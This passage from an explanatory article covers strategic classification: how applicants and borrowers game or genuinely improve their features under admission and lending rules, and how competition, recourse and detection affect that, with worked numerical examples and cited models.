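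The result depends on users knowing which provider is right for them. If users in the three-provider example chose at random from the same predictions, the better model would lower their loss from 0.47 to 0.33. People can try several music services and keep the one they like, so the assumption is plausible there, but a patient usually can't do this with three diagnoses. The setup also leaves out prices and data collection and gives every provider the same features.

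### Gaming or improvement

The model of Hardt and colleagues treats every change of features as gaming, because the institution is trying to predict whether the person was qualified before the change. That assumption fits someone who buys books and never reads them, but a borrower who pays off a debt to get a better credit score may have become more likely to repay. Whether adaptation is a problem depends on whether the changed feature affects the outcome or only predicts it.

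With two universities, one can undermine the incentives that the other creates. Suppose a point of test coaching improves a student's later performance by 0.1, and a point of portfolio work improves it by 0.5. Under university 2's first set of weights, applicants improve by $0.1\times5.5+0.5\times4.5=2.8$. After university 2 shifts weight to the test, they improve by only 2.2. University 1's applicants then have scores 0.9 higher than under the first weights, but their later performance is 0.6 lower, and university 2 has no reason to take that loss into account.

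People may still manipulate their features even when an institution offers them a way to really improve. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) models people who can do nothing, manipulate their features with little effort and an uncertain result, or improve with more effort and be sure of acceptance. In every type of equilibrium, people close to the cutoff, about whom the institution is least certain, choose manipulation.

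Defending against gaming burdens honest applicants. With a cutoff of 69 books, a qualified family for whom books are twice as expensive can afford only nine more, so the university rejects such a family if it started with 50 to 59. A cutoff of 50 would let in unqualified families with as few as 31. If the university's loss counts only wrong decisions, it also gives no weight to what qualified families spend. Keeping the rule secret is a common alternative, but Hardt and colleagues consider it fragile because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from past decisions.

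Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, study the burden on qualified borrowers by modeling populations of lenders and borrowers. Lenders choose a low, medium or high cutoff for approving loans. Qualified borrowers choose whether to pay to strengthen their applications, and unqualified borrowers choose between faking their qualifications and improving them. More successful strategies spread through each population. In the baseline case, lenders tend to become strict, and qualified borrowers pay to strengthen applications that should already be good enough.

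Better detection of faking reduced this harm, as did recourse, which means telling rejected applicants what they could change to qualify. When strict lenders offered recourse, the system could cycle: lenders relaxed their cutoffs, faking spread, lenders became strict again, and borrowers went back to improving. Faster retraining could also lead to a state in which faking by unqualified borrowers prevails, so it is not a reliable remedy, even though it gives gamers less time to adapt to a fixed rule.

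Competition doesn't reliably remove the burden. In the model from *Performative Power*, firms undercut each other's cutoffs until no firm can influence applicants' features, but in Couto and colleagues' model, lenders gradually become stricter. Every firm in the first model has a strong reason to win applicants from its rivals, so that model seems more relevant to lenders short of customers than to universities with too many applicants.

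Institutions can also learn to reward the wrong thing. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) simulates applicants who choose between deep and shallow research, and recruiters who see how many papers each applicant has and whether the applicant passed a test. Both sides copy whatever currently works best for their side. In one regime, all the strategic applicants choose shallow work, and recruiters learn to hire everyone with many papers, including those who fail the test.

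A lender can test whether borrowers responded to a rule change by really improving or by faking their features. To do this, it compares repayment before and after the change among borrowers who reported the same features. Repayment should stay about the same if borrowers improved and the features capture what matters, and it should fall if they faked. The lender also needs to record when its competitors changed their rules, because borrowers may have been responding to those changes.
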